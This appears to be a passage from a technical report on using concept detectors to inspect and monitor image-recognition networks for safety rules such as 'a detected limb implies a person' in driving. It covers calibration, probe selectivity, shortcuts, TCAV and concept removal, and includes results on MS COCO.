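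Part of the gap comes from the labels. The label for a wrist on a person 200 pixels tall is a disc 10 pixels wide. A detector that marks a disc twice as wide, centred on the wrist, has found it but scores only 0.25. The coarse grid of a deep layer makes it hard to avoid marking too large an area. A leg is usually thicker than the line drawn to label it, so marking the whole leg also lowers a detector's score.

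The limbs rule does not need exact outlines. If the area marked "wrist" spreads over the forearm, the rule still gives the right result, because the forearm belongs to the same person. The harmful errors are detector responses outside any person, which cause false alarms, and limbs the detector misses entirely. The overlap score combines these errors with harmless spreading, so an assessor should ask for figures on each harmful error separately.

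The share of limbs found is most informative when measured on people the network missed, because those are the only cases the rule can catch. A detector that finds 90 percent of arms overall may find them mainly on large, clearly visible people whom the network already reports. The published overlaps also leave out false responses in empty scenes, because the researchers kept only images that contained the body part being tested. If each of the five detectors responded wrongly in 2 percent of empty scenes, the combined condition "body part" could be wrong in up to 10 percent of them.

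The researchers also compared training objectives by how well calibrated the resulting detectors were. They grouped the predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group.

On Mask R-CNN, plain cross-entropy gave a maximum error of 0.146. The Dice loss, which rewards overlap directly, gave 0.621, and cross-entropy with extra weight on the rare concept pixels gave 0.879. Yet the expected error with the Dice loss was only 0.010. Most pixels in a photograph are background, where a confidence near 0 is easy to get right, so this average can be very low even when the confidences on possible limbs are badly wrong. An assessor who sees only the expected error should also ask for the maximum,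 or for the expected error over only the pixels relevant to the rule.

Which loss gives the higher overlap depends on the threshold. Across the five body parts, plain cross-entropy averages 0.297 at its best thresholds, compared with 0.265 for the Dice loss. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the Dice loss scores higher, with 0.263 compared with 0.239 for cross-entropy.

Schwalbe and colleagues used a Laplace approximation to improve the detector's confidences after training. It replaces the single best set of weights with a bell-shaped distribution of plausible ones and averages the detector's answers over it, which takes little computation because the detector has so few weights. For the detector trained with weighted cross-entropy, the correction lowered the expected calibration error from 0.083 to 0.022, but the maximum error only fell to 0.772. With plain cross-entropy, the maximum error only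 fell from 0.146 to 0.140. In this experiment, choosing the right training objective improved calibration more than correcting the detector afterwards.

### Linear or non-linear

A network may encode a concept in a way that no flat surface can separate, which is a reason to use a more flexible detector. But such a detector, like any large model attached to a layer, may learn to recognise legs by itself. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues point out that it could do so even if the network only copied its input.

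Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the risk that a detector memorises its labels instead of reading the concept from the network. They worked with ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained detectors to read the word's part of speech from that list. They then gave each distinct word a random label and trained the same kinds of detector to predict it. The random labels are unrelated to grammar, so a detector can succeed at this control task only by memorising which word has which label. They call the detector's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

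A linear detector reached 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A detector with an additional layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra layer barely improved accuracy on grammar but made the detector much better at memorising. Reducing that layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the method researchers most often used to restrain such detectors, did not reliably raise selectivity.

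For safety work, the decision also depends on the detector's purpose. A flexible detector that recognises legs by itself could still be useful as an alarm, since it might detect a pedestrian the network has missed. But it could not support the claim that the network had registered a leg and failed to act on it.

### Which layer

Early layers usually represent colours and textures best, and later layers represent objects and their parts. Fong and Vedaldi found that performance generally improved with depth, except for colours. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues trained detectors for "head", "torso" and "legs" in ten layers of the object detector Faster R-CNN. The detectors' F1 score, which combines the share of concept instances found with the share of detections that are correct, rose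 from 0.53 in the earliest layer to 0.95 in the ninth. The best layer can differ even between concepts in the same rule. On Mask R-CNN, Schwalbe and colleagues detected eyes, legs and ankles from one layer and arms and wrists from the next.

Choosing a layer by accuracy alone can lead to the wrong choice. Hewitt and Liang's linear detector was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Individual words are apparently easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a detector memorise.

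Detectors for the same concept in two layers are also not interchangeable. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) asked whether adding a concept vector to the activations of one layer can have the same effect as adding another vector in a later layer. They proved that it can only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly along the concept's direction. When they searched for a matching pair of vectors for "striped" in ResNet-50, a common image classifier, some mismatch always remained. They suspect that different layers represent different components of a concept, and recommend building detectors in several layers. An engineer who moves a detector to another layer therefore has to repeat the check there.

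### How many labels, and from where

Mikriukov and colleagues trained detectors with 20, 40, 60 and 80 images per concept and recommend at least 40 to 60, because results with 80 were usually only slightly more stable. Negative examples are usually much easier to collect, since random images will often do. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly in proportion to the number of random examples, so halving the typical deviation takes about four times as many random examples.

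Testing needs more labels than training. If a detector is right on 18 of 20 test images, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 70 and 97 percent. A safety argument that depends on the detector's error rate needs hundreds of test images for each concept, and more if it needs separate rates for children, partly hidden people or night scenes.

Reusing existing annotations, such as the joints in MS COCO, reduces the labelling work, but the concept is then only as precise as the annotation. Mikriukov and colleagues instead had an algorithm search the network's activations on images of people for recurring patterns. They inspected 30 of these patterns and kept three that matched "legs", "head" and "torso". This method finds concepts that the network represents clearly, so it is less suited to checking whether the network represents a concept that a safety requirement demands.

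With a vision-language model, trained on images together with text, an engineer can skip the labelling, because the model turns a word such as "leg" directly into a vector. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe a growing body of work that obtains concept vectors from such models, and cite evidence that a linear map can often transfer them to other networks. Some of the proofs discussed later rely on such a map. An engineer can add a concept this way within minutes, but the meaning of "leg" then comes from the model's training text instead of labelling instructions that an assessor can read. The map is a further source of error. An assessor still needs human-labelled test images to find out whether the detector works.

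### Controls for shortcuts

A detector can score well by responding to something that usually accompanies the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues demonstrated this on ResNet-50. They trained an ordinary detector for a concept such as "horse" and collected images without horses that it had wrongly classified as showing one. They then trained a second detector with these images as its "horse" examples. Although none of those examples contained a horse, the second detector could distinguish real horse images from others. Over 148 concepts, detectors trained on these errors averaged 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for ordinary detectors and 50 percent for guessing.

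They also compared the detectors' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. The two detectors for the same concept averaged 0.62, while those for "sink" and "toilet" reached 0.44. Some of this similarity follows from the procedure, since the first detector selected the second one's examples. Those examples may also include animals that look like horses. But the accuracies alone show that 81 percent is weak evidence that a detector has found its concept, because a detector trained without the concept scores within seven points of it.

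Pictures of where the detectors responded revealed some of the shortcuts. The "car" detector responded to road surfaces and vegetation, and the "building" detector often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Training the detector on marked outlines, or using the same weights at every position, made it follow the concept more closely. The 1×1 convolution does both. This matters for the limbs rule because a detector that classifies only whole images could seem to detect arms while actually responding to people in general. If the network failed to register a person, that detector would not respond either, and the rule would appear to hold. Training on outlines penalizes responses to the torso, which makes this shortcut harder to learn.

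Control tasks can also catch shortcuts, and researchers still use them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the baseline for interpreting a detector's accuracy. But control-task results need careful interpretation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the paper's own detector scored 74.5 percent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, although other tests in the paper had shown it to be the most selective of the detectors compared. The paper concludes that the method's underlying assumption can fail. Control tasks assume that random labels attached to words cannot be read from the activations, but the activations may well encode which word it is.

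A control therefore has to match the shortcut that an assessor suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses detectors to predict whether an activation taken from a language model's written reasoning will help when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a detector could score well just by recognising an activation's position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the true labels among activations from the same position and trained control detectors on the shuffled labels. The real detectors scored higher in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

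The same idea would work for driving data, where frames from one recording share a street, weather and lighting. An engineer could give each recording a random label, train a detector on those labels, and check whether it can predict them for unseen frames from the same recordings. If it can, accuracy on test frames from recordings used in training will overstate how well a detector trained on "leg" detects legs, and the engineer should keep whole recordings out of the training set for testing.

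### Dependence on the examples

Detectors for the same concept can test well and still differ greatly if they were trained on different images. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained detectors for 32 concepts on the same network twice, once with images from the ADE20k collection and once with images from Pascal. Both sets worked reasonably well, on average scoring an image with the concept above one without it 92 percent of the time on ADE20k and 88 percent on Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two detectors for a concept was only about 0.08, so their weights pointed in almost unrelated directions. For "rock" it was slightly negative. The collections differ considerably in content. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images.

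Two detectors with different weights can still give the same answers, because their weight vectors can differ mainly in directions in which the activations hardly vary. A more direct check is to run both detectors on images from the intended setting and count how often they disagree. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing example images that resemble the network's training data. For a safety case, the images also need to resemble the setting in which the rule will apply.

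The examples without the concept, called negatives, need to be chosen as carefully as those with it. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and built detectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. The detectors reached 50 to 65 percent accuracy with random skin images as negatives, and 60 to 75 percent with images that experts had labelled as free of the feature. Detectors for irrelevant properties of the photographs, such as dark corners or a ruler in the picture, reached 80 to 90 percent. The choice of negatives also affects which concept the detector learns. A detector that separates irregular streaks from no streaks may have learned to detect streaks of any kind, and the only way to find out is to test it on images with regular streaks.

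### Concepts that occur together

To study correlated concepts, Nicolson and colleagues generated three sets of images of simple shapes and trained a network on each. In the first set, every colour was equally likely for every shape, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In the second, triangles were the only red shapes, and a small association appeared. In the third, "red" and "triangle" occurred only together, and their vectors became almost as similar as vectors computed repeatedly for the same concept. The vector for "red" also pointed away from those for "blue" and "green", so it partly represented "not blue and not green".

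Traffic signs come close to the third case, because practically every octagonal sign on German roads is a red stop sign. A detector for "octagonal" trained on ordinary photographs may therefore detect stop signs instead. The requirement that anything not octagonal is not a stop sign would then hold almost regardless of what the network did, because both sides of the requirement would measure the network's response to stop signs. To rule this out, an engineer needs test images that separate the concepts, such as a blue octagon or a round sign with the word STOP, even if no such sign exists on the road. A quick first check is to compare the weights of all the detectors in a rule, since detectors for concepts that should be independent shouldn't have nearly parallel weight vectors.

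### Backgrounds

Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues tested how much detectors depend on an object's surroundings. They cut objects out of their images, pasted them onto photographs of other scenes, and measured how the overlap changed from one kind of scene to another. The study covered 70 concepts from two image collections and seven networks.

The average overlap for "car" was 11 percent higher in fields than on arbitrary backgrounds, 7 percent lower on roads and 28 percent lower among machinery. For "street sign", it was 10 percent higher in fields and 10 percent lower on roads. The overlap for "person" changed less, falling 2 percent on roads and 7 percent among machinery. These are relative changes, so a drop of 10 percent takes an overlap of 0.40 to 0.36. Some of the decline on roads may come from unlabelled cars and signs in the photographs, though the researchers filtered the backgrounds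 and do not think that label errors fully explain it. Worse detection of street objects in street scenes is a bad sign for a driving application.

The same technique helps to find the cause. If training the detector on varied backgrounds removes the drop, the problem was in the detector's training examples. If the drop remains, the network itself may represent the object differently in front of a road. Training on varied backgrounds improved the detectors, and a single round of replacements in one late layer was enough to produce useful results. An assessor can therefore reasonably expect this test to be done routinely.

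### Retraining and new conditions

Two training runs on the same network and concept should produce similar detectors. Mikriukov and colleagues trained each detector 15 times from different starting conditions and compared the weights. On the object detector YOLOv5, detectors with one weight per channel had average cosine similarities between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the layer. Detectors with a separate weight for every channel and position had averages between 0.35 and 0.71. They multiply this similarity by the F1 score to measure stability. On the detector network SSD, the best layer reached 0.91 with the smaller detectors and 0.71 with the larger ones. The images were artificial, with cut-out body parts on random noise, so detectors trained on images of real streets may be less stable.

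These figures come from training the detector repeatedly on a fixed network. If the developer retrains the network, its channels may take on different roles, and the detector's old weights may no longer work. Every software update that changes the network therefore requires training new detectors and repeating the checks.

A detector's performance can also change when the images change, even if the network stays the same. In the background study, detectors trained on original photographs had 21 percent more overlap for "bird" and 18 percent more for "sheep" on other original photographs than on random backgrounds. For "person", they had 6 percent less. An ordinary held-out test set shares patterns with the training photographs, such as typical backgrounds, so it can overstate performance elsewhere by an amount that varies by concept.

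Position can cause a similar failure. When Nicolson and colleagues trained detectors on images with stripes only on the left, the detectors' weights were concentrated on the left. If a detector with separate weights for each position learned "leg" from pedestrians on the pavement, at the edges of the picture, it might respond weakly to someone lying in front of the car. A 1×1 convolution largely avoids this because it uses the same weights at every position.

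Fog, darkness and a dirty lens pose a harder problem, because a detector reads activations from the network it is checking. If fog weakens those activations, the network may miss a pedestrian and the detector may miss the legs, so the limbs rule raises no alarm. A good result in clear weather doesn't rule this out. An engineer can test for it by adding increasing amounts of fog or frost to the same labelled images, up to the limits of human recognition that Hu and colleagues measured. If the detector's hit rate falls together with the network's, the rule offers little protection in those conditions.

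## Inspecting what the network has learned

An engineer with a reliable detector for each concept in a rule can check whether the network encodes the concepts that matter and ignores those that don't, whether it encodes related concepts similarly, and which simple rules reproduce its decisions. These checks concern what information the activations contain. To find out whether the network acts on that information, the engineer has to change the activations and see how the output changes, or calculate that effect.

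### Concepts the network should and should not encode

Schwalbe checks whether a network encodes a concept by training a detector for it in each suitable layer and taking the best result. A poor result in a single layer is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. On DeeplabV3, a network that assigns every pixel of an image to a class, her detector for "eye" reached an overlap of 0.35 in a late layer and only 0.10 in an early one.

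It is less clear how good the best result has to be. A pass mark would be easier to justify if networks with better encodings also performed their task better. Schwalbe concluded that they do after comparing two object detectors with the same architecture, but the results in her thesis contradict this unless a label is swapped. The thesis reports that the network trained on real images was about 1.5 times as accurate as the one trained on synthetic images, while the network trained on synthetic images had scores 1.2 to 1.7 times as high for six body parts.

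Showing that a network ignores a concept requires a different procedure. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) examined whether a person's size in the picture changes how a network encodes body parts. Size in the picture depends mainly on distance, so such a change might make the network detect people less reliably at some distances than at others. Schwalbe used concept detectors for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes to test two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and the object detector Mask R-CNN.

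The MS COCO images don't come with distances, so she estimated each person's height in the picture from the marked joints and standard body proportions. Where several pairs of joints gave different heights, she kept the largest, because a limb that points towards the camera looks shorter than it is. She then sorted people into "far" (20 to 38 percent of the height of the image, which she had padded to a square), "middle" (38 to 71 percent) and "close" (71 to 133 percent), and made three comparisons:

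- She tested detectors trained on all sizes on each size separately. The scores differed by no more than she expected, given that the overlap score penalises errors on small objects more heavily. She gave no figure for the expected difference, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.
- On the two classifiers, she also trained detectors on one size only. Some of these did worse on their own size than the detectors trained on all sizes. Examples of other sizes therefore helped, which suggests that the network encodes a near leg and a distant leg in much the same way.
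- She compared the detectors' weights. In the best layers, the cosine similarity between a single-size detector and the all-size detector was above 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 45 degrees. The "far" detectors deviated most.

Schwalbe concluded that the encoding is mostly independent of size. The evidence supports this for the sizes she tested, but those sizes exclude many of the people a driving system has to detect. She could estimate a height for only about 46 percent of the annotated people, because very small people and crowds have no marked joints. She also discarded anyone below 20 percent of the image height. If a square image covers 40 degrees, an adult 1.7 metres tall fills 20 percent of its height at about 12 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than a second, so an engineer would have to repeat the study with much more distant pedestrians.

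Checks are simpler for a concept such as "street light", which is either present or absent, than for size, which has many possible values. Schwalbe suggests training a detector for the irrelevant concept. If no layer yields a working detector, the network is unlikely to depend on the concept, provided that the training itself worked. If a detector works, its weight vector should be perpendicular to those of the detectors for relevant concepts in the same layer.

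### Whether related concepts have similar encodings

An engineer can check the requirement that "arm" be closer to "leg" than to "eye" by comparing the cosine similarities between the three detectors' weight vectors in one layer. In the same three networks, Schwalbe found no negative similarities between body parts, which fits the fact that the presence of one body part doesn't rule out another. Eyes differed most from the other parts, hands were close to arms, and feet were close to legs. The parts were less alike in the later layers, where the detectors also worked better.

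Some of this similarity probably comes from the labels, because the dot that marks a foot lies at the end of the line that marks a leg. On a coarse grid, the two labels often share cells, and detectors trained on the same cells will have similar weights whatever the network encodes. Arm and leg labels rarely overlap, so the similarity between their detectors is better evidence that the network groups limbs together. Since this requirement is only loosely tied to safety, the check is more useful for noticing oddities than for accepting or rejecting a network.

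### Rules an auditor can read

A proxy model is a readable model trained to imitate the network's outputs. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, built one from logical rules about detected concepts and their positions. Their networks had to tell whether the eyes, nose and mouth in a face collage were in their usual places or scrambled. The researchers adapted AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 to this task with 18,002 images. Each network then classified more than 99 percent of 1,998 test images correctly.

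They obtained the rules in four steps:

1. Concept detectors mark the eyes, nose and mouth in each image. The researchers trained each detector 15 times and averaged the weight vectors, because single runs varied.
2. A program reduces each marked area to a point at the middle of its largest connected patch. For the eyes, it keeps the two largest patches.
3. The program compares the points and records facts such as "this image contains a nose" and "the nose is above the mouth".
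4. Aleph, a program for inductive logic programming, searches for rules that fit these facts. It picks an image that the network classified as a face and writes the most specific rule that this image satisfies. It then drops conditions so that the rule covers more of the images classified as faces, while still excluding the others. If some faces remain uncovered, it starts again with one of those.

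Aleph learned from 100 of the test images, 50 from each class, chosen because the network's confidence was closest to 0.5. These images should show most clearly where the boundary between the classes lies for the network. However, some had confidences of 0 or 1, so very few images had confidences in between.

For VGG16, the result was a single rule:

$$\text{nose}(A) \land \text{mouth}(B) \land \text{above}(A, B) \land \text{above}(C, A) \rightarrow \text{face}$$

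An image is a face if it has a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose. The table shows the rules for all three networks and their fidelity, which is how often the rule and the network gave the same answer on the 1,998 test images.

| Network | Conditions, besides a nose and a mouth | Fidelity | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | Nose above mouth, another part above the nose | 99.75% | 5 |
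| VGG16 | Nose above mouth, another part above the nose | 99.60% | 8 |
| AlexNet | Another part above the mouth, and both above and to the left of the nose | 99.05% | 19 |

The 1,998 images included the 100 used for learning, but even if the rules matched the networks on all 100, fidelity on the other 1,898 would still be about 99 percent or higher.

The networks' own accuracy is a bigger problem for interpreting these figures. A rule that described faces perfectly would agree with each network on more than 99 percent of the images because the network is nearly always right, so high fidelity doesn't show that the rule describes how the network decides. A better test is whether the proxy repeats the network's mistakes, but each network made fewer than 20, too few to measure this well.

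Each disagreement is worth examining individually. A detector may have put the nose in the wrong place, so the rule was applied to incorrect information. The rule may also be too simple, or the network may have made a mistake where the rule gave the right answer. Only the last case directly reveals a fault in the network. The paper doesn't break the disagreements down by cause.

VGG16's rule also omits the eyes, but this doesn't show that VGG16 ignores them. With four features in four places, a nose with a mouth below it and something above it occurs only in a normal face, so Aleph may have left the eyes out because they added nothing. To find out, an auditor could give VGG16 faces with only one eye, or with an ear in place of an eye.

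Street scenes would be much harder because the method assumes one nose, one mouth and two eyes per image, whereas a street can contain any number of arms and legs. Rabold and colleagues didn't check whether their concepts covered everything the networks relied on. If a network also used the spacing between features, for example, the rules could not express it.

### Information that is present but unused

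A concept can be readable from a network's activations without affecting its output. Huang and Chang (2025) showed this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* using a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that token. Huang and Chang trained the network to count black squares and rectangles, up to ten per image, until it made no errors on the test images.

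They then used activation patching. They ran the network on an image with two objects and on the same image with one object removed, then copied a single token's activations from one run into the other at the same layer. If the answer changed to match the image the activations came from, the token affected the output at that layer.

In the final layers, a linear detector could read the total count from an object's token with more than 90 percent accuracy, but copying that token did not change the answer. The detector did much worse in the middle layers, although copying the token there changed the answer from one to two. For the CLS token, the detector's accuracy passed 90 percent in the middle layers, but copying the token affected the answer only in the final layers. The researchers found the same pattern across 20 pairs of images. They tentatively suggest that the network has stopped passing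 information from the patches to the CLS token by the final layers.

For the limbs rule, this means that a detector for "arm" could work almost perfectly on the late patches of such a network even if the network's answer no longer depended on them. Other types of network show the same mismatch. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, a property was readable from every layer of one model but affected the output mainly at certain layers. In another model, changing the readable direction had no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the features a detector reads in a language model do not drive the model's answers.

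Correlations in the test images can also make a concept the network does not use look important. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a microscope lens in view, so it could not have learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma. They then added a lens to some of the melanoma images in the test set. The more strongly the lens correlated with melanoma in the test images, the more important a linear detector made the lens appear. The lens's share of the total importance of 18 concepts and diagnoses rose to as much as 12 percent.

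Their own method considers all the concepts and the correct answer together. It calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains, and assigns any overlap to the stronger one. It attributed less than 1 percent of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. The lens appeared in the early layers because it was in the picture, but disappeared before the output. In a classifier trained with a lens in 40 percent of the melanoma images, the lens remained prominent up to the output.

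Rane and colleagues also applied the method to a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The method pointed to the person's sex as the main influence. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3 percent, so most of the original network's advantage over guessing had come from recognising sex.

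The same approach could help show whether a pedestrian detector relies on street lights. But the method observes activations without changing them, so Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly recommends using concept detectors only to form hypotheses about what a network uses.

### Sensitivity scores

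The best-known way to connect a concept to the output is TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced. It measures how the output would respond if the activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. Let $h_k(a)$ be the network's score for class $k$, calculated from a layer's activations $a$, and let $v_c$ be the detector's weight vector scaled to length 1. The sensitivity for an input $x$ is

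$$S_{c,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v_c) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_c$$

where $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the class score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of images $X_k$ of class $k$ for which this sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{c,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{c,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

For example, if a small step towards "striped" raises the "zebra" score for 90 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.9. TCAV scores near 1 indicate a mostly positive influence, scores near 0.5 a neutral one and scores near 0 a mostly negative one (*α-TCAV*, 2026). An auditor who wants to show that a network ignores street lights should therefore look for a score near 0.5, not 0.

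Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues train the detector many times, typically 500, with different random negative examples. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test eliminated "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on four networks whose behaviour could be checked independently. The networks were trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different share of wrong words in the captions for each network. Accuracy on images without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely followed these results. The paper also tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence the output most. The 50 people who looked at these maps correctly judged whether the picture or the caption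 mattered more only 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

A stable score well above 0.5 is better evidence that the network uses a concept than a detector's accuracy is, because the score involves the rest of the network. But it counts only the sign of the sensitivity, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on the output for every image scores 1. The vector may also mix concepts. If the "arm" vector partly points towards "person in general", the "person" output will respond to it even if the network doesn't use arms. Finally, the sensitivity describes only the effect of a very small step along the vector, which may not predict what would happen if the arm were absent.

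The scores can also be unstable. *E-TCAV* (2026) describes disagreement between runs and between layers. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that some variation can remain however many random images the researcher uses. If the output doesn't respond to the concept on some images, small errors in the vector decide whether those images count as positive. According to *Concept activation vectors* (2025), the score depends on a rather arbitrary choice of negative images, and an attacker can push it towards 0 or 1. An assessor should therefore ask the developer to settle on the negative images before calculating any scores, and should repeat the calculation with a different set.

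### Removing or replacing a concept

A more direct test removes the concept from the activations and runs the rest of the network. The simplest method subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the detector's weight vector:

$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot w_c}{\|w_c\|^2}\, w_c$$

The earlier detector has weights 2 and −1. For a cell with activations 1.5 and 0.5, $a \cdot w_c$ is 2.5 and $\|w_c\|^2$ is 5, so the edit subtracts half the weight vector and leaves activations of 0.5 and 1. These give $a' \cdot w_c = 0$. The same edit makes this product 0 for every cell, so the detector gives every cell the same score and can no longer tell a leg from a wall. If the network now misses people it found before, this suggests that it was using the concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this kind of test to Elazar and colleagues, who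 applied it to language models.

If the output stays the same, the network may still be using another copy of the concept. A detector needs only one copy to work well, so its weights can miss the others. The engineer should train a new detector on the edited activations, and if it succeeds, the removal was incomplete. Copies can also exist outside the edited layer. Mask R-CNN combines activations from several layers, so removing "leg" from one layer leaves it in the others. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) raises a similar problem for image generators, which may still contain the information needed to draw a dog after they stop producing dogs.

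If the output does change, the edit may have removed more than the concept. Arms and hands have similar weight vectors, so removing "arm" also removes part of "hand". *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines an ideal removal as one that changes the network's answer on every input with the concept and on no others. Real methods fall short of this. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) compares three, each of which must balance removing the concept completely against leaving the other activations intact. Two controls help detect collateral damage. The engineer can apply the edit to images without arms, where it should have little effect, and can remove a random direction of the same size to see how much damage any edit of that size would do.

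Edits can also produce activations that no real image would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this often happens with a wide range of methods. Sometimes it is harmless, but it can also activate parts of the network that normally stay inactive, so the result may seem to confirm a mechanism the network never uses. Comparing the edited activations with those from real images reveals the more obvious cases.

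Copying activations from another real image, as in the counting experiment, reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the combination of activations may still be unnatural. When Huang and Chang copied one object's token from an image with three objects into an image with one, the network's answer was "two", which was wrong for both images.

A removal test therefore supports the claim that a network uses a concept if removing the concept changes the output on images that contain it, hardly changes the output on images that don't, and has a much larger effect than removing random directions. The test supports the claim that the network does not use the concept only if the output stays the same after the engineer has removed every copy that a new detector can find. Where possible, the engineer should also edit the image itself, for example by painting out a street light, since this doesn't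 depend on a concept detector.

### Using the findings

Inspection is most useful for finding faults that nobody had written a rule about. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 1, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and it often rated grade 1 cases as grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. An engineer could turn that into a testable rule that adding the aneurysm concept to the activations should not raise the score for grade 1.

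Inspection can also suggest which test images to collect. With only 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried when a network recognised dumbbells. The obvious next step is to test the network on images of dumbbells that nobody is holding. If a pedestrian detector turns out to be sensitive to street lights, the engineer should collect images of people at crossings without street lights.

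However, a proof about a readable proxy may not hold for the network the proxy imitates. An engineer could prove that the rules for VGG16 never accept a face without a nose, but VGG16 disagreed with those rules on 8 of 1,998 images. At that rate, a network that processes ten camera images a second would disagree with its proxy about once every 25 seconds. The rate could be much higher on unfamiliar images, or on images altered to fool the network without changing the detected concepts.

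## Testing a rule on data and monitoring it in operation

An engineer can avoid relying on a proxy by evaluating the rule on the network itself, one image at a time. Schwalbe and colleagues tested the limbs rule this way on Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, using 2,693 photographs from MS COCO. They needed labels to train the concept detectors but not to evaluate the rule, so the same calculation can run on a test set or in a moving car.

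### From pixels to scores

The detectors' maps and the network's person rectangles give each pixel a body-part value $a$ and a person value $b$, from which a program calculates how far "body part implies person" holds there. One minus that truth value is the pixel's alarm value. In product logic it comes to

$$M = a(1-b)$$

A pixel with a body-part value of 0.9 and a person value of 0.3 therefore has an alarm value of 0.63. The alarm value is high only where the detectors respond strongly and the network's person value is low.

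The researchers compared networks by averaging the truth values over all pixels and images, which gave each network a single consistency score. To find odd cases, they ranked the images by score and examined the worst ones by hand.

The alarm score for an image had to react to a small area, because one missed face hardly changes the average over a whole photograph. The score was therefore the highest average alarm value in any window of 33 by 33 pixels, which is roughly the height of a head in these images. A single stray pixel adds less than 0.001 to a window's average, while a missed head can fill the window. The pixel values also show where the problem is, so a car's software could ignore alarms far from the car's path.

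### Results on MS COCO

To judge the alarms, the researchers compared them with the annotated people. They counted a pixel as missed if it lay inside an annotated person's rectangle but the network's person value there was at most 0.5. They counted an image as faulty if missed pixels filled at least half of any 33-pixel window, which happened in 27.7 percent of the images. The share was 49.1 percent with 17-pixel windows and 95.0 percent with single pixels, presumably because predicted rectangles rarely match the annotated ones exactly.

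The table gives the range of results across the logics, with and without calibration. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency over the data set | 0.991–0.994 | 0.975–0.988 |
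| Area under the ROC curve, pixels | 0.829–0.834 | 0.840–0.847 |
| Area under the ROC curve, images | 0.619–0.632 | 0.671–0.696 |
| F1 for images, best threshold | 0.455–0.466 | 0.749–0.755 |
| F1 for images, threshold 0.5 | 0.144–0.295 | 0.411–0.592 |

The pixel results look better than the image results partly because many pixels show sky or road, where the monitor can easily be correct in giving a low alarm value. For decisions about whole images, the monitor is only moderately better than guessing.

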